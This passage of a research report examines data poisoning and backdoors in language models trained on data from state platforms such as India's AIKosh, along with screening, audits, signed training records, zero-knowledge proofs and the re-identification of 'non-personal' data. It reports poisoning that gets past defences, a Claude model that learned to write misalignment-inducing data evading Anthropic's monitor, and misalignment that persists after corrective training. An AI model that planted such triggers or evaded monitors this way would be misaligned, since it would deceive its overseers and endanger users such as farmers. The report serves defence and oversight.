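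The bird-name figures are less certain because another AI model classified which replies sounded like the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues found this model lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

### A possible explanation

In the number-list experiment, every poisoned example was a list of numbers and came from Michael, so the examples could not show which of these two features went with German. Training tends to favour the smallest adjustment that fits the data, and the task is a much more prominent feature than a name, so the model associates German with number lists. When Michael asks an ordinary question without a number list, the model answers in English.

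The clean examples are also number lists, but they come from other users and have no link to German. That leaves only Michael's name to explain the difference, so it becomes the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression, a standard method for estimating how much each feature contributes to an outcome:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constant a represents the resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c represents the resistance to linking it with the trigger. The researchers set a at 50 and c at 1,500 for illustration.

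With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% before the developer adds any clean examples. Adding closely matching clean examples raises L to 37% with 1,000 examples, 69% with 10,000 and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated, L stays at 3% however much the developer adds. With only 50 poisoned examples, L never rises much above 3%.

Clarke and colleagues treat this as a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why one of their models learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

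This explanation may also account for the apparent conflict with the earlier results. In their harmful-request tests, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused. The data already contained this contrast, so more clean examples added little.

### Mixing several datasets from one platform

A developer building a Konkani assistant might combine four question-and-answer datasets from the same platform. Suppose some questions in one dataset begin with the name of the office that collected them, and someone has tampered with the answers to those questions. A reviewer who trains a test model on only the altered rows might see nothing unusual. The other three datasets contain the same kind of questions without the office's name, so adding them could provide the contrast from which the model learns to treat the name as a trigger.

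All four signatures would be valid, and three of the four contributors would be honest. The platform's approval of each dataset would not cover the combination, because no one at the platform knows which datasets a developer will mix.

Standard formats, which platforms encourage for good reasons, could make the problem worse because they make datasets from different contributors resemble each other. Clarke and colleagues saw the strongest effect when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. In the cheating experiment, replacing the matching clean data with four common general-purpose datasets reduced misaligned replies from 15.7% to between 6.0% and 9.7%. In the number-list experiment, general instruction data produced no German replies.

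Developers should therefore test the model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that include the distinctive features of each source, such as its headings, templates and names. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising these features before mixing, but have not tested whether this works. Developers who try it can still keep each row's source label in a separate column that the training program never feeds to the model.

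The language tests used only two small models and poisoned data that the researchers made themselves. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones before it learned the German backdoor. In the other model, the effect disappeared when the researchers changed how they adjusted the weights. Nobody has yet shown the effect with datasets that developers had independently published and combined.

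### Who can add data to a state platform

IndiaAI's *Expressions of Interest (EOI) for AIKosh Partners for Dataset Contributions* (2025) invites companies, universities and non-profits with a verifiable legal status. It promises "backend validation" of each dataset before publication. The listed evaluation criteria are a complete description, an eligible organisation, and a fit with the platform's aims and the law. They do not include a test for poisoned rows, and the platform's terms disclaim active pre-screening.

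These rules keep out casual vandals but would be a smaller obstacle to a well-funded attacker, who could register a company or recruit someone inside an approved institution. Sachdeva proposes letting qualified individuals contribute, since the organisations-only rule excludes freelancers and independent data scientists. That would bring in useful data, but the platform would have to trust more people.

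The approved organisation often did not create the data. When a programme such as Bhashini relies on volunteers, an institution's signature may cover the work of thousands of strangers. Hershkovitz warns that malicious annotators can hide a few false labels among many accurate ones, and estimates that a coordinated group of 3–5% could significantly change a model's behaviour. The estimate comes from research into mislabelling and online task workers, not government campaigns. A field worker who records a villager face to face is more likely to notice a false contribution than someone who collects answers through a web form.

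AIKosh's *Bodo Monolingual Dataset* contains nearly 490,000 sentences in Bodo, a language of north-east India. Most come from TDIL, a government language technology programme, and the rest were scraped from Bodo news sites. The dataset's author claims no ownership of the text, and CivicDataLab helped validate the dataset and add it to the platform. A signature from any of these parties could confirm which sentences the file contains, but none of them wrote the news articles.

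AIKosh's *ISHAAN Parallel Corpus* has a much shorter provenance chain. Professional translators produced its sentence pairs for a government-funded project. The six institutions that ran the project are named, and the version history identifies the person who uploaded the files, so a developer with doubts about a translation would know whom to ask.

### How large datasets for smaller languages are

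Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Many datasets for smaller languages fall within that range, including *IKS-Instruct* (2026), which covers Indian knowledge systems in several languages, and *Pragyaan* (2025), which covers ten Indian languages. Singh and Kumar's *AdiBhashaa* offers translations from Hindi into four tribal languages. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (2025) describes using machine-translated instructions to adapt models to languages with little data.

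*BYOL* (2026) reports that Aya, a set of 204,000 human-written examples in 65 languages, has only 688 in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa.

The table compares these sizes with 90 examples, the upper end of the range in the GPT-3.5 language test.

| Dataset | Examples | 90 examples as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Bodo sentences on AIKosh | About 490,000 | 0.02% |
| *IKS-Instruct* | 24,795 | 0.4% |
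| *Pragyaan*, all ten languages | 22,500 | 0.4% |
| *AdiBhashaa*, each language | About 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Machine-translated instructions, each language | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Aya, Chichewa only | 688 | 13% |

One person could enter 90 examples in a day or two, so the work involved would not by itself stop a malicious volunteer. But a small dataset is also easier to inspect. A fluent speaker could read all 688 Chichewa examples in a few days, whereas nobody is likely to read 490,000 Bodo sentences. For the smallest languages, the main difficulty may be finding a fluent speaker with time to review the data.

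Developers usually add other material to such a small collection. For Chichewa, *BYOL* used examples translated from five widely used languages. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that these additions would do little to dilute the effect of any poisoned examples in the original collection. If the added examples resembled the poisoned ones closely enough, they might even provide the contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe.

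These comparisons are rough. The figure of 90 comes from one OpenAI model that learned to switch from English to German, and none of the experiments used a low-resource language or data from a state platform. A model trained on little Bodo text might need more or fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor in that language.

### Documented cases

Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning, none of which involves a state data platform. Two are research demonstrations. One is the work by Carlini and colleagues on expired web addresses and Wikipedia copies. In the other, from 2018, researchers altered the training data for a program that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The attack changed the predicted doses for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. A wrong dose of warfarin can cause fatal bleeding, so this is a useful warning about numerical health tables,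 although no patient was treated using the altered predictions.

The other two cases happened outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users sent abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. In the second case, investigators found more than 1,900 links across 44 language editions of Wikipedia to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that posed as news sources.

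Hershkovitz concludes that the network poisoned AI training data. The evidence for the links is strong, but the evidence for an effect on training is weaker. Hershkovitz notes that popular chatbots gave no warning when people asked about material from the network, but a chatbot that searches the web could repeat such material without having trained on it.

No state platform appears on this list, but that is only mildly reassuring. People notice a vandalised chatbot immediately, while a backdoor in a farm-advice model might go unnoticed until someone used the trigger. Even then, the developer might take the result for an ordinary mistake.

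### Honest errors and bad labels

A contributor can corrupt a model without meaning to. Suppose the staff who label 20,000 citizens' complaints get 200 wrong at random. Those mistakes follow no pattern, so they probably make the model only a little less accurate. But if one office misreads its instructions and marks 200 unresolved land disputes as "resolved", the mistakes are consistent, and the model may learn to label other land disputes the same way.

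Such errors could also create a backdoor by accident. If the 200 land disputes all carry the office's letterhead, the model may learn to treat the letterhead as a sign that a complaint needs no action. The handwritten-digit experiment was similar, with a white patch in place of the letterhead. Clarke and colleagues planted the patch on purpose, but training would have worked the same way if a faulty scanner had left it there.

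Careless work is common where people label data for small payments. Hershkovitz cites a study of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for short tasks, that found 25–35% of responses suspicious or unreliable. Government translators and field workers may do much better, but a platform would have to check a sample of their work to know.

Even accurate data can have unwanted effects. Every archaic bird name in the experiment was once the real name of a bird, yet training on those names led models to adopt a 19th-century persona. Old land records that a national library published in good faith might likewise influence how a model trained on them writes about caste or property. Nobody appears to have tested this with government archives.

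A platform should respond differently to malice and carelessness. An honest contributor will usually fix an error once someone reports it, so a simple way to report errors and a prompt new version may be enough. A malicious contributor might fix the reported rows and leave others in place, so the platform should review everything that contributor has uploaded. At first, though, the platform may not know which kind of contributor it is dealing with.

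### The reply from supporters of signing

Supporters of signing accept that a signature does not make data safe, but argue that it makes a bad contributor easier to identify and harmful data easier to withdraw.

When a developer finds a backdoor in an unsigned file, the suspects include the contributor, the platform's staff, the operator of a mirror and any intruder along the way. A valid signature rules out changes made after signing, so investigators can concentrate on the contributor, its suppliers and anyone who might have stolen its login. The risk of being named should also deter universities and established companies, which have reputations to lose.

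AIKosh already holds some of the information needed for a recall. Its terms allow it to give contributors the name, email address and usage of people who download their data. The platform could use the same records to warn everyone who downloaded a faulty version. But a malicious contributor could use this information to find out which developers had downloaded the poisoned data.

The platform can also stop further distribution by removing the content or closing the account, including when other users report a violation. A contributor who approved someone's access to a restricted dataset can later revoke that access. These powers protect future users but do not retrieve copies already downloaded or change models already trained on the data.

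Developers of those models would have to retrain them without the bad rows or correct the behaviour. Tracing can make correction much easier, because investigators who find the poisoned rows can see what the model learned from them, and the developer can then write examples that teach the opposite. In tests by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 targeted examples greatly weakened one backdoor, while general clean training took about 100,000 examples to nearly remove another. The models and behaviours differed, so the comparison is approximate.

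Withdrawing all of an institution's data is a crude remedy when a single volunteer caused the problem. If a ministry gives each participant a code and attaches it to every row they contribute, it can withdraw only that volunteer's rows. It could also check the volunteer's earlier contributions, which a signature on the whole dataset would not allow.

This reply is strong for faults that somebody discovers but weaker for a backdoor that stays hidden, because nobody starts an investigation or a recall until something looks wrong. Deterrence also fails against an attacker who sets up a company for a single upload and then abandons it. A platform could reduce that risk by having a fluent speaker or subject expert examine a new contributor's first few datasets before release, even if it cannot do this for every contributor.

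## Whether screening and training records find what signatures miss

Supporters and critics of signing disagree mainly about where a platform with limited money should put its effort. The answer depends on how well the alternatives work. A platform or developer can screen the data before training, test the model afterwards, or keep records that connect the finished model to its data.

### How screening works

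The simplest screens look for rows that stand out. A duplicate check finds rows that repeat the same text. A word-frequency check compares how often each word appears in the dataset and in a trusted one, so an odd phrase planted in 250 rows would show up. An outlier check converts each row into numbers that represent its meaning, then flags rows far from the rest.

Other screens look for particular content. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built several to find training documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One measures how densely a document uses names from a list. Another learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful documents. A third uses a language model trained on harmful text and flags documents that the model predicts unusually well. A data platform could borrow these methods, but only for content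 it can describe in advance, and a planted answer about pesticides is hard to describe this way because it uses much the same words as a genuine one.

A language model can also rate how suspicious each row is. It needs only instructions, not labelled examples, but it will probably do worse in a language for which it has little training data, such as Bodo.

All these screens flag some clean rows too. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 rows contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screen catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean rows. It flags 225 poisoned rows and about 4,990 clean ones, so a reviewer has to read about 23 rows for each poisoned one found. At a minute a row, the review takes about 87 hours. But it may be worth doing, because only 25 poisoned rows get through, and Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples for a backdoor to work most of the time in their main tests on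 GPT-3.5.

### Poison that survives the screen

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that screening with word-frequency checks and review by a language model stops standard kinds of poisoning. They then tested 11 defences against a subtler kind, in which a model developed a fondness for a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, after training on short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests.

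None of the defences reliably stopped the attack, although some were stronger than any real platform could manage. In one test, the researchers told the reviewing model exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. In another, a different model rewrote every answer in the dataset. They also trained a classifier on known poisoned rows to sort rows into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

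The poison also passed between unrelated models, which was difficult with earlier attacks of this type. In one test, Google's Gemma-3 generated 20,000 examples with Reagan as the target. The attack then succeeded on 96% of test questions in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% in Gemma-4-12B. The success rate was zero in models trained on clean data.

This attack needs far more control over the data than the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. In the main experiments, every row was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues added clean rows, the effect depended on the share of poisoned rows rather than their number, so 2,000 poisoned rows among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A single volunteer could therefore have little effect on a large collection, but an institution that contributed a whole dataset of machine-written answers could have a large effect. A platform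 should at least ask contributors whether a model wrote their data and, if so, which one.

An attacker can also learn to beat a particular screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with what they call a deliberately one-sided game. They had a Claude model write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small experimental model pursue aims its developers did not want, which is known as misalignment. The examples also had to get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against that monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

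The researchers' summary gives no success rate, but Voss (2026) reports success in every run in the news article *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*. Voss also reports that the researchers reproduced the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

An outsider who can upload only once and gets only a yes or no would find the task much harder. Platforms can keep it hard by limiting repeat submissions and withholding the scores of individual rows, but honest contributors then get less help fixing their mistakes. Anthropic treats the monitor as one of several defences, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using the data that passed to improve future monitors.

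According to Voss, the data got past the monitor because the monitor applied its threshold to each row separately. Checking the dataset as a whole might catch some of what a row-by-row check misses, but the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested compared many rows and poisoned data still got through.

### What an average score hides

If screening misses poisoned data, the developer may still notice its effect on the model. But a targeted attack may barely change the model's accuracy on unseen examples, which is the usual test.

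Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small program to identify vehicles from sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Of about 9,600 recordings, 84% were of cars and 2.7% of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 of the truck recordings as cars. The resulting program mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

A simple bound explains why the overall score is such a poor alarm:

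ΔA ≤ β

Here ΔA is the fall in overall accuracy and β is the share of test examples in the targeted category. If trucks make up 2.7% of the test examples and the attack affects only trucks, overall accuracy can fall by at most 2.7 percentage points. Ordinary variation between training runs can hide a change of that size.

A developer can detect this attack with little effort by calculating accuracy separately for each category, which would show that the program no longer recognises trucks. The same check could cover each district in a complaints model or each dialect in a speech model, if the test set has enough examples of the rare ones.

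The 48 labels were also a larger change than they sound, because they covered about a quarter of the trucks in the training data. Some of Dahme's counts are inconsistent. The strongest version of the attack supposedly changed 192 truck labels, but the training data contained only about 182 trucks.

### Why a hidden trigger is harder to find

Checking each category does not expose a backdoor, because the model behaves normally in every category until the trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 letters from citizens, a test on 1,000 letters would miss it about 90% of the time. If the attacker chooses a phrase that nobody would write by accident, no number of ordinary letters will reveal it. Guessing the phrase is unlikely to work either, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion possible three-word phrases.

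The trigger can also be a context rather than a phrase. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code. The researchers trained it further on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, as a developer might do to repair it. The retrained model gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions only 0.1% of the time. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data, it still showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight questions.

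Developers should therefore test a model in settings that resemble its training data. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can activate poison in a mixture of datasets, so developers who train on a mixture can ask the model the same questions with and without each source's distinctive features. For four datasets with five features each, asking 500 questions once without the features and once with each of the 20 would require 10,500 answers.

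Such a test produces false alarms too, because a model's answers vary somewhat even when nothing is wrong. If the developer investigates every difference that chance alone would produce 5% of the time, a clean model will produce about one false alarm across the 20 features. Repeating the test with new questions would rule out most of these. The test also misses any trigger the developer did not think to list.

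Auditors can instead try to get a model to show the behaviour. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models direct questions, used a program called Petri in which one language model questions another, and had some models complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but they did worse when the behaviour depended on a password. The researchers recommend adding methods that examine a model's internal workings. These methods require access to the weights, which developers do not get when they fine-tune through a company's online service.

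An audit's warning is weak evidence of poisoning until the auditor has run the same audit on clean models and counted the false alarms. A platform that publishes models could help by keeping a set of clean and deliberately poisoned models for auditors to test, in the languages it serves.

### Recording what went into a model

Screens and audits are direct checks for poisoned data. Training records show what data the developer used, so that people can act when someone finds a fault.

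A basic training record is an attestation that lists the hashes of the dataset, the training code, the settings, the starting model and the final weights. The developer signs it and publishes it in a transparency log. The main computation is hashing the files. If the developer is honest, the record is enough to support a recall, but it doesn't prove that the listed data produced the listed weights, so a developer could train on something else and sign a false record.

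Dahme proposes signing each stage rather than only the result. In the vehicle example, the stages include recording the sounds, labelling them, computing numerical features from them and splitting them into training and test sets. Each stage signs its output, and the next stage checks that signature before it starts. A hash tree covers every recording together with its label, so changing one label stops the training. The signatures use a method that resists attacks by quantum computers. Dahme did not measure how much time this adds.

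The signatures catch an intruder who changes labels after someone has signed them, but if a dishonest annotator labels 48 trucks as "car", the first stage signs the false labels. Dahme therefore goes too far in concluding that cryptographic controls of this kind are the only reliable defence against the attacks in the study. Dahme's own comparison of defences also lists per-category accuracy as a check that catches the relabelling.

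### Repeating part of the training

If an auditor repeats the training and gets different weights, the training record may still be accurate, because two runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights. A short stretch of training is more predictable and should produce almost the same result each time, given the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order.

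Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses records kept during training. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different moments, and records which data it used between them. An auditor then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the saved copies. But Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *SciCheck* that later researchers found ways to forge logs that pass this check, using less computation than honest training requires.

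Nguyen and colleagues make forgery harder by having the developer commit to the details early. Their method, SciCheck, works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a blueprint that fixes the dataset, the model's design and the training settings.
2. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes the root of a hash tree built over that pass's checkpoints, and so cannot alter them later without detection.
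3. The auditor picks random stretches of the run and repeats them from the saved checkpoints.
4. The auditor also trains a separate reference model and compares the statistics of the two runs.

If the developer fabricated a share s of the run and the auditor repeats k stretches, the chance that the fake passes is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With a tenth of the run fabricated, this limit is 35% for 10 stretches and below 5% for 29. In the experiments, which used 10 stretches, between 31% and 47% of runs with a tenth fabricated passed, depending on the type of model. The highest figure is above the limit mainly because of chance in which stretches the auditor drew, though one fake passed because the auditor drew a stretch that the developer had partly computed.

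SciCheck caught every run in which the developer had changed the labels or tampered with every step. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one of the three types of model and none for the other two. Most of this success came from repeating the stretches of training. The statistics could not distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the forger copied genuine figures and added a little noise.

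Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the auditor had to train the reference model. The tested models had at most 500,000 weights, while the smaller of Sarvam AI's two government-backed models has 30 billion, or 60,000 times as many.

SciCheck is weakest against someone who alters a single stretch of training to plant a backdoor. The auditor catches this only if they happen to draw that stretch, and the chance of that was 1.5% to 12% in these runs. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the method does not yet check that the stretches form one continuous run ending in the submitted model. Comparing the hashes at the ends of neighbouring stretches would fix this.

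Even a perfect version of this audit would not detect a dataset that was poisoned before the blueprint named it, because the auditor repeats the training on the same corrupt data and gets matching results. In the experiments, a developer secretly changed labels in the agreed data, whereas a contributor could corrupt the data before anyone agrees to use them.

### Proofs that keep the data private

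An auditor who repeats the training needs to see the data, which a ministry could not allow for restricted health records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by letting a developer convince others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Akgül and colleagues apply such proofs to the fine-tuning itself. The developer first publishes the root hash of the dataset and a description of the training settings. For each training step, a program proves that the examples came from that dataset and that the developer calculated the weight changes by the stated method. The program then combines these proofs into one. When the researchers deliberately changed the settings partway through a run, the proof failed.

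This is the strongest link between data and model among these designs, and it takes the most computation to create. Proving each step took 16.8 seconds in the smaller configuration and 31.2 seconds in the larger one, on a server with several high-end graphics processors. At 64 pairs per step, one pass through 20,000 sentence pairs, about the size of one language in *AdiBhashaa*, takes 313 steps. The smaller configuration would need about an hour and a half to prove those steps one after another, and nearly 15 hours for a set of 200,000 pairs.

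The method limits computation by covering only fine-tuning that adds a small number of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also replaces some calculations with approximations, which made the models 2–3% worse at predicting text. Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned, so it is hard to estimate how much computation a model of a particular size would require.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) tries to avoid proving every training step. The dataset's owner signs a description that includes its root hash. The developer fine-tunes a model, calculates how much each weight changed, and combines these changes with numbers derived from the signed description. The proof confirms that the signature is genuine and the developer did this arithmetic correctly. It also covers the user's question and the model's answer, so nobody can reuse it for a different answer.

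Under the design by Namazi and colleagues, a developer who obtained a properly signed dataset but trained only on a different one could apparently still produce a valid proof. The arithmetic works for any set of weight changes, including those from training on another dataset, and the formal security test counts a proof as forged only if the owner never signed the dataset's description. The design therefore does not seem to support their conclusion that a valid proof shows the dataset influenced the model.

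The reported speed is also uncertain. Proofs for a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in the main tests, but a comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. The same three timings also appear in both a test that varied the number of model layers and one that varied the number of datasets, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

| Method | What a successful check establishes | Measured cost | What users must still trust |
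|---|---|---|---|
| Basic signed record | The developer made this claim about the data and weights | Mostly the time to hash the files | The developer's honesty |
| Dahme's signed stages | Nobody changed a stage's output after it was signed | Not measured | Whoever supplies the first labels, and each signer |
| Proof-of-learning | The repeated stretches match the log | Up to 3.8 GB of checkpoints for a model with 500,000 weights | That the developer did not forge the log |
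| SciCheck | The repeated stretches used the agreed data and settings | 1.5–2.3 times the cost of retraining | The auditor, and the stretches not drawn |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Every step used the published dataset and settings | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step to prove, under 0.2 seconds to check the final proof | The contents of the dataset and its description |
| ZKPROV | The developer held a signed description of the dataset | 0.8–122 seconds to prove, depending on which figure is right | The owner who signs, and that the developer trained on the data |

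Every method in the table takes the original data as given.

### A corrupt dataset found after six months

The records become useful once someone finds a fault by other means. Suppose a state data platform publishes 18,000 farmers' questions with expert answers. In January it releases version 2, which adds 2,000 more. In July, an agronomist notices that 120 answers recommend ten times the safe dose of a pesticide. All 120 questions mention the same farming cooperative, so a model trained on them could have learned to give the dangerous dose whenever a farmer mentions the cooperative.

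By then, 400 accounts have downloaded the dataset, 150 of them version 2. Developers have fine-tuned nine models on version 2, and others have built two more models from those nine. The table shows what the platform and the developers can do with and without signed training records and a source label on every row.

| Task | With the records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Find when the bad rows entered | Compare the signed versions and trace the rows to one contributor | Search for old copies, if anyone kept them |
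| Find the affected models | Search the log for version 2, then for models built on the ones it finds | Write to all 400 accounts and wait for replies |
| Find the bad rows in a training file | Look up their source labels | Search the text, allowing for spelling corrections and other edits |
| Retrain | Remove the bad rows and repeat the recorded procedure | Reconstruct the data and settings from memory |
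| Warn users | Match the dates when each affected model was in service | Warn everyone who ever used the service |

The platform should act before it knows the full extent of the damage. It should stop new downloads of version 2, publish a signed notice with the version's root hash, and keep a copy for investigators. It should also review the contributor's other uploads.

The search of the log finds all 11 models only if every developer published a record. Some will not have, so the platform still needs its download list to reach them. That list omits people who copied the file from a colleague or a mirror. AIKosh's voluntary links between models and datasets might fill some of these gaps.

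One of the nine developers has source labels showing that 104 of the 120 bad rows survived cleaning and went into her training file. She shuffled the data, so she probably can't save time by returning to a checkpoint from before the model saw any of them. Even 10% of the way through the run, the chance that the model had seen none of the 104 is about 0.002%. The safe course is to fine-tune the original starting model again without the bad rows, which should be affordable for 20,000 examples.

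She could instead train the existing model on correct answers about the cooperative. This is quicker, and in tests by Souly and colleagues, a small number of targeted examples greatly weakened a backdoor. But corrective training may only hide the problem. In the GPT-4o experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, the bad behaviour no longer appeared in standard tests after further training, but it remained in the model. Corrective training is therefore better as a temporary measure, alongside a rule that sends questions about pesticide doses to a human adviser.

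Before releasing the new model, she should ask the old and new models the same questions, with and without the cooperative's name. The old model should show the fault, which confirms that the test works. If the new one shows it too, another dataset in her mixture probably contains similar rows.

A developer with no records has a harder time. If he still has the training file, he can search it for the 120 answers, but his cleaning program may have changed their wording enough that an exact search would miss them. If he deleted the file, he can only test the model with the cooperative's name. A dangerous answer would confirm the problem, but safe answers would leave him unsure, because the same contributor might have planted another, undiscovered trigger.

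Some developers will have a reason to hide the connection. To avoid paying for a recall, a developer who sold a model to a state agriculture department might claim to have used version 1. A basic signed record from January would contradict that claim if it listed version 2, but a developer who planned to deceive could have listed version 1 from the start. A proof of the training steps would be worth producing in this case, and the department could require one in the contract for any model that advises on doses.

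The last task is to warn the farmers. If the developer recorded when each set of weights was in service, and the affected model ran from March to July, she can warn only the people who used the service in those months. She should send the warning before retraining is finished, because some of them may be about to spray.

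## Whether data labelled non-personal can be traced to people

A dataset that nobody has tampered with or poisoned can still expose the people it describes. If a farmer rings a government call centre, deleting his name from the record hides him from strangers, but a neighbour might still recognise him from his village and the debt he mentioned. Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. De-identification is meant to prevent this, for example by shifting dates or replacing a village with its district.

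Governments that publish de-identified records usually consider them safe enough if the de-identification was careful. They judge this by what a recipient could realistically do with the data. No method removes the risk entirely, and requiring one to do so would keep health and farming records from researchers who could use them to save lives. Supporters of this view can also point out that expert attackers working on millions of records have often identified only a handful of people with any confidence.

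Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) take the opposing view in *Health Data in an Open World*, arguing from their own work on Australian medical claims that detailed records about individuals cannot be both useful and safe once anyone can download them. They favour sharing data for research and want governments to publish spending figures and other non-sensitive data openly. But they object to open files with one record per person, because a long record contains so many facts that some combination of them fits nobody else.

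### How few details single a person out

A rough count shows how quickly ordinary facts narrow a population. India has about 1.4 billion people. Suppose a dataset gives each person's year of birth (100 possible years), sex and postcode (20,000 possible postcodes). The table shows how many people would share each combination, or cell, if the population were spread evenly.

| Details in the dataset | Number of cells | Average people per cell |
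|---|---|---|
| Birth year and sex | 200 | 7 million |
| Birth year, sex and postcode | 4 million | 350 |
| Full date of birth, sex and postcode | 1.46 billion | 0.96 |

A crowd of 350 offers some protection, but adding the day and month of birth reduces it to about one. That doesn't make everybody unique, because chance leaves some cells empty and puts several people in others. If people fall into cells at random, the probability that a given person is alone is:

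P(unique) = e^(−λ)

Here λ is the average number of people per cell. With λ = 0.96, the result is about 38%, or more than 500 million people.

Real populations are spread unevenly across cells. If half of the cells held 90% of the people, about 24% of the population would be unique instead of 38%, but in the sparse half about 83% of people would be unique. Averages therefore understate the risk to the people most exposed, who tend to live in small places or belong to small groups. A man of 97 in a mountain village may be the only person with his combination of birth year, sex and postcode.

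Longer records make people easier to identify. A medical history contains hundreds of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person has had a certain operation. Ten such facts would divide the 350 people in one of the larger cells among 1,024 possible groups, about three for every person, if each fact were true of half the people and unrelated to the other facts.

An attacker can identify a person whose record is unique only if the attacker knows the facts that make it unique and knows or guesses that the person is in the dataset. Much of the disagreement is about how often both conditions hold.

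### What "non-personal" means in India

AIKosh was set up to share non-personal data. The fullest official account of that term is the *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020), prepared for the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY). The report applies the term both to data that never related to a person, such as weather readings or measurements from factory machines, and to personal data that was later anonymised.

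The committee concluded from industry feedback and its own research that large collections of anonymised data can be de-anonymised, especially when someone combines several of them. It recommended that organisations tell people at the point of collection that their data may be anonymised and reused, and let them opt out. The opt-out would not apply to data that an organisation had already anonymised.

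The committee wanted a dataset to count as non-personal until someone re-identified people in it, at which point personal data law would apply again. This is a weak rule for open data, because the label depends on whether re-identification has happened, not on how likely it is. An insurer that matched the records to its customers would have no reason to announce it, so the dataset would keep its label. If the match became public, the dataset's status would change only after people had downloaded copies.

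These were proposals, based on a data protection bill that the government withdrew in 2022. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers data about an individual who is identifiable from the data, but it does not define anonymisation. An Indian agency deciding whether a table of patients is non-personal must therefore judge for itself what "identifiable" means.

### The EU ruling on who is looking

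The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. European courts have had to decide which data counts as personal. The hardest cases involve pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key linking each code to a name.

*EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

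The court held that pseudonymised data are not personal for everybody in all cases. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that the answer depends on whether a particular recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The same file can be personal for the agency that holds the key and anonymous for a consultant without it. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it still had to tell them who would receive those comments.

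This helps governments least when they publish data openly, because then everyone is a recipient. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, makes this point with an earlier case about a press release. The court had considered whether investigative journalists could identify a person from the release, since press releases are written for journalists and some of them are skilled researchers. The operator of a state data platform has to consider whether journalists, insurers, data brokers or neighbours could identify the people in its files.

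The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that went out for consultation in July, turn the case law into a test. A dataset passes if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual from it. If it fails any of these, the publisher has to analyse further whether anyone could really single a person out. The likelihood doesn't have to be zero, only insignificant, so the EDPB accepts the central premise of those who favour publication. It then adds several conditions that are hard for an open platform to meet:

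- The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the dataset, not just on average. Otherwise the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder treats the exposed part separately.
- A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal ban, and is only a supplement to technical protection. A platform's terms of use are at best a contract.
- Publishers should not rely on recipients having no motive, because motives are hard to prove and can change.
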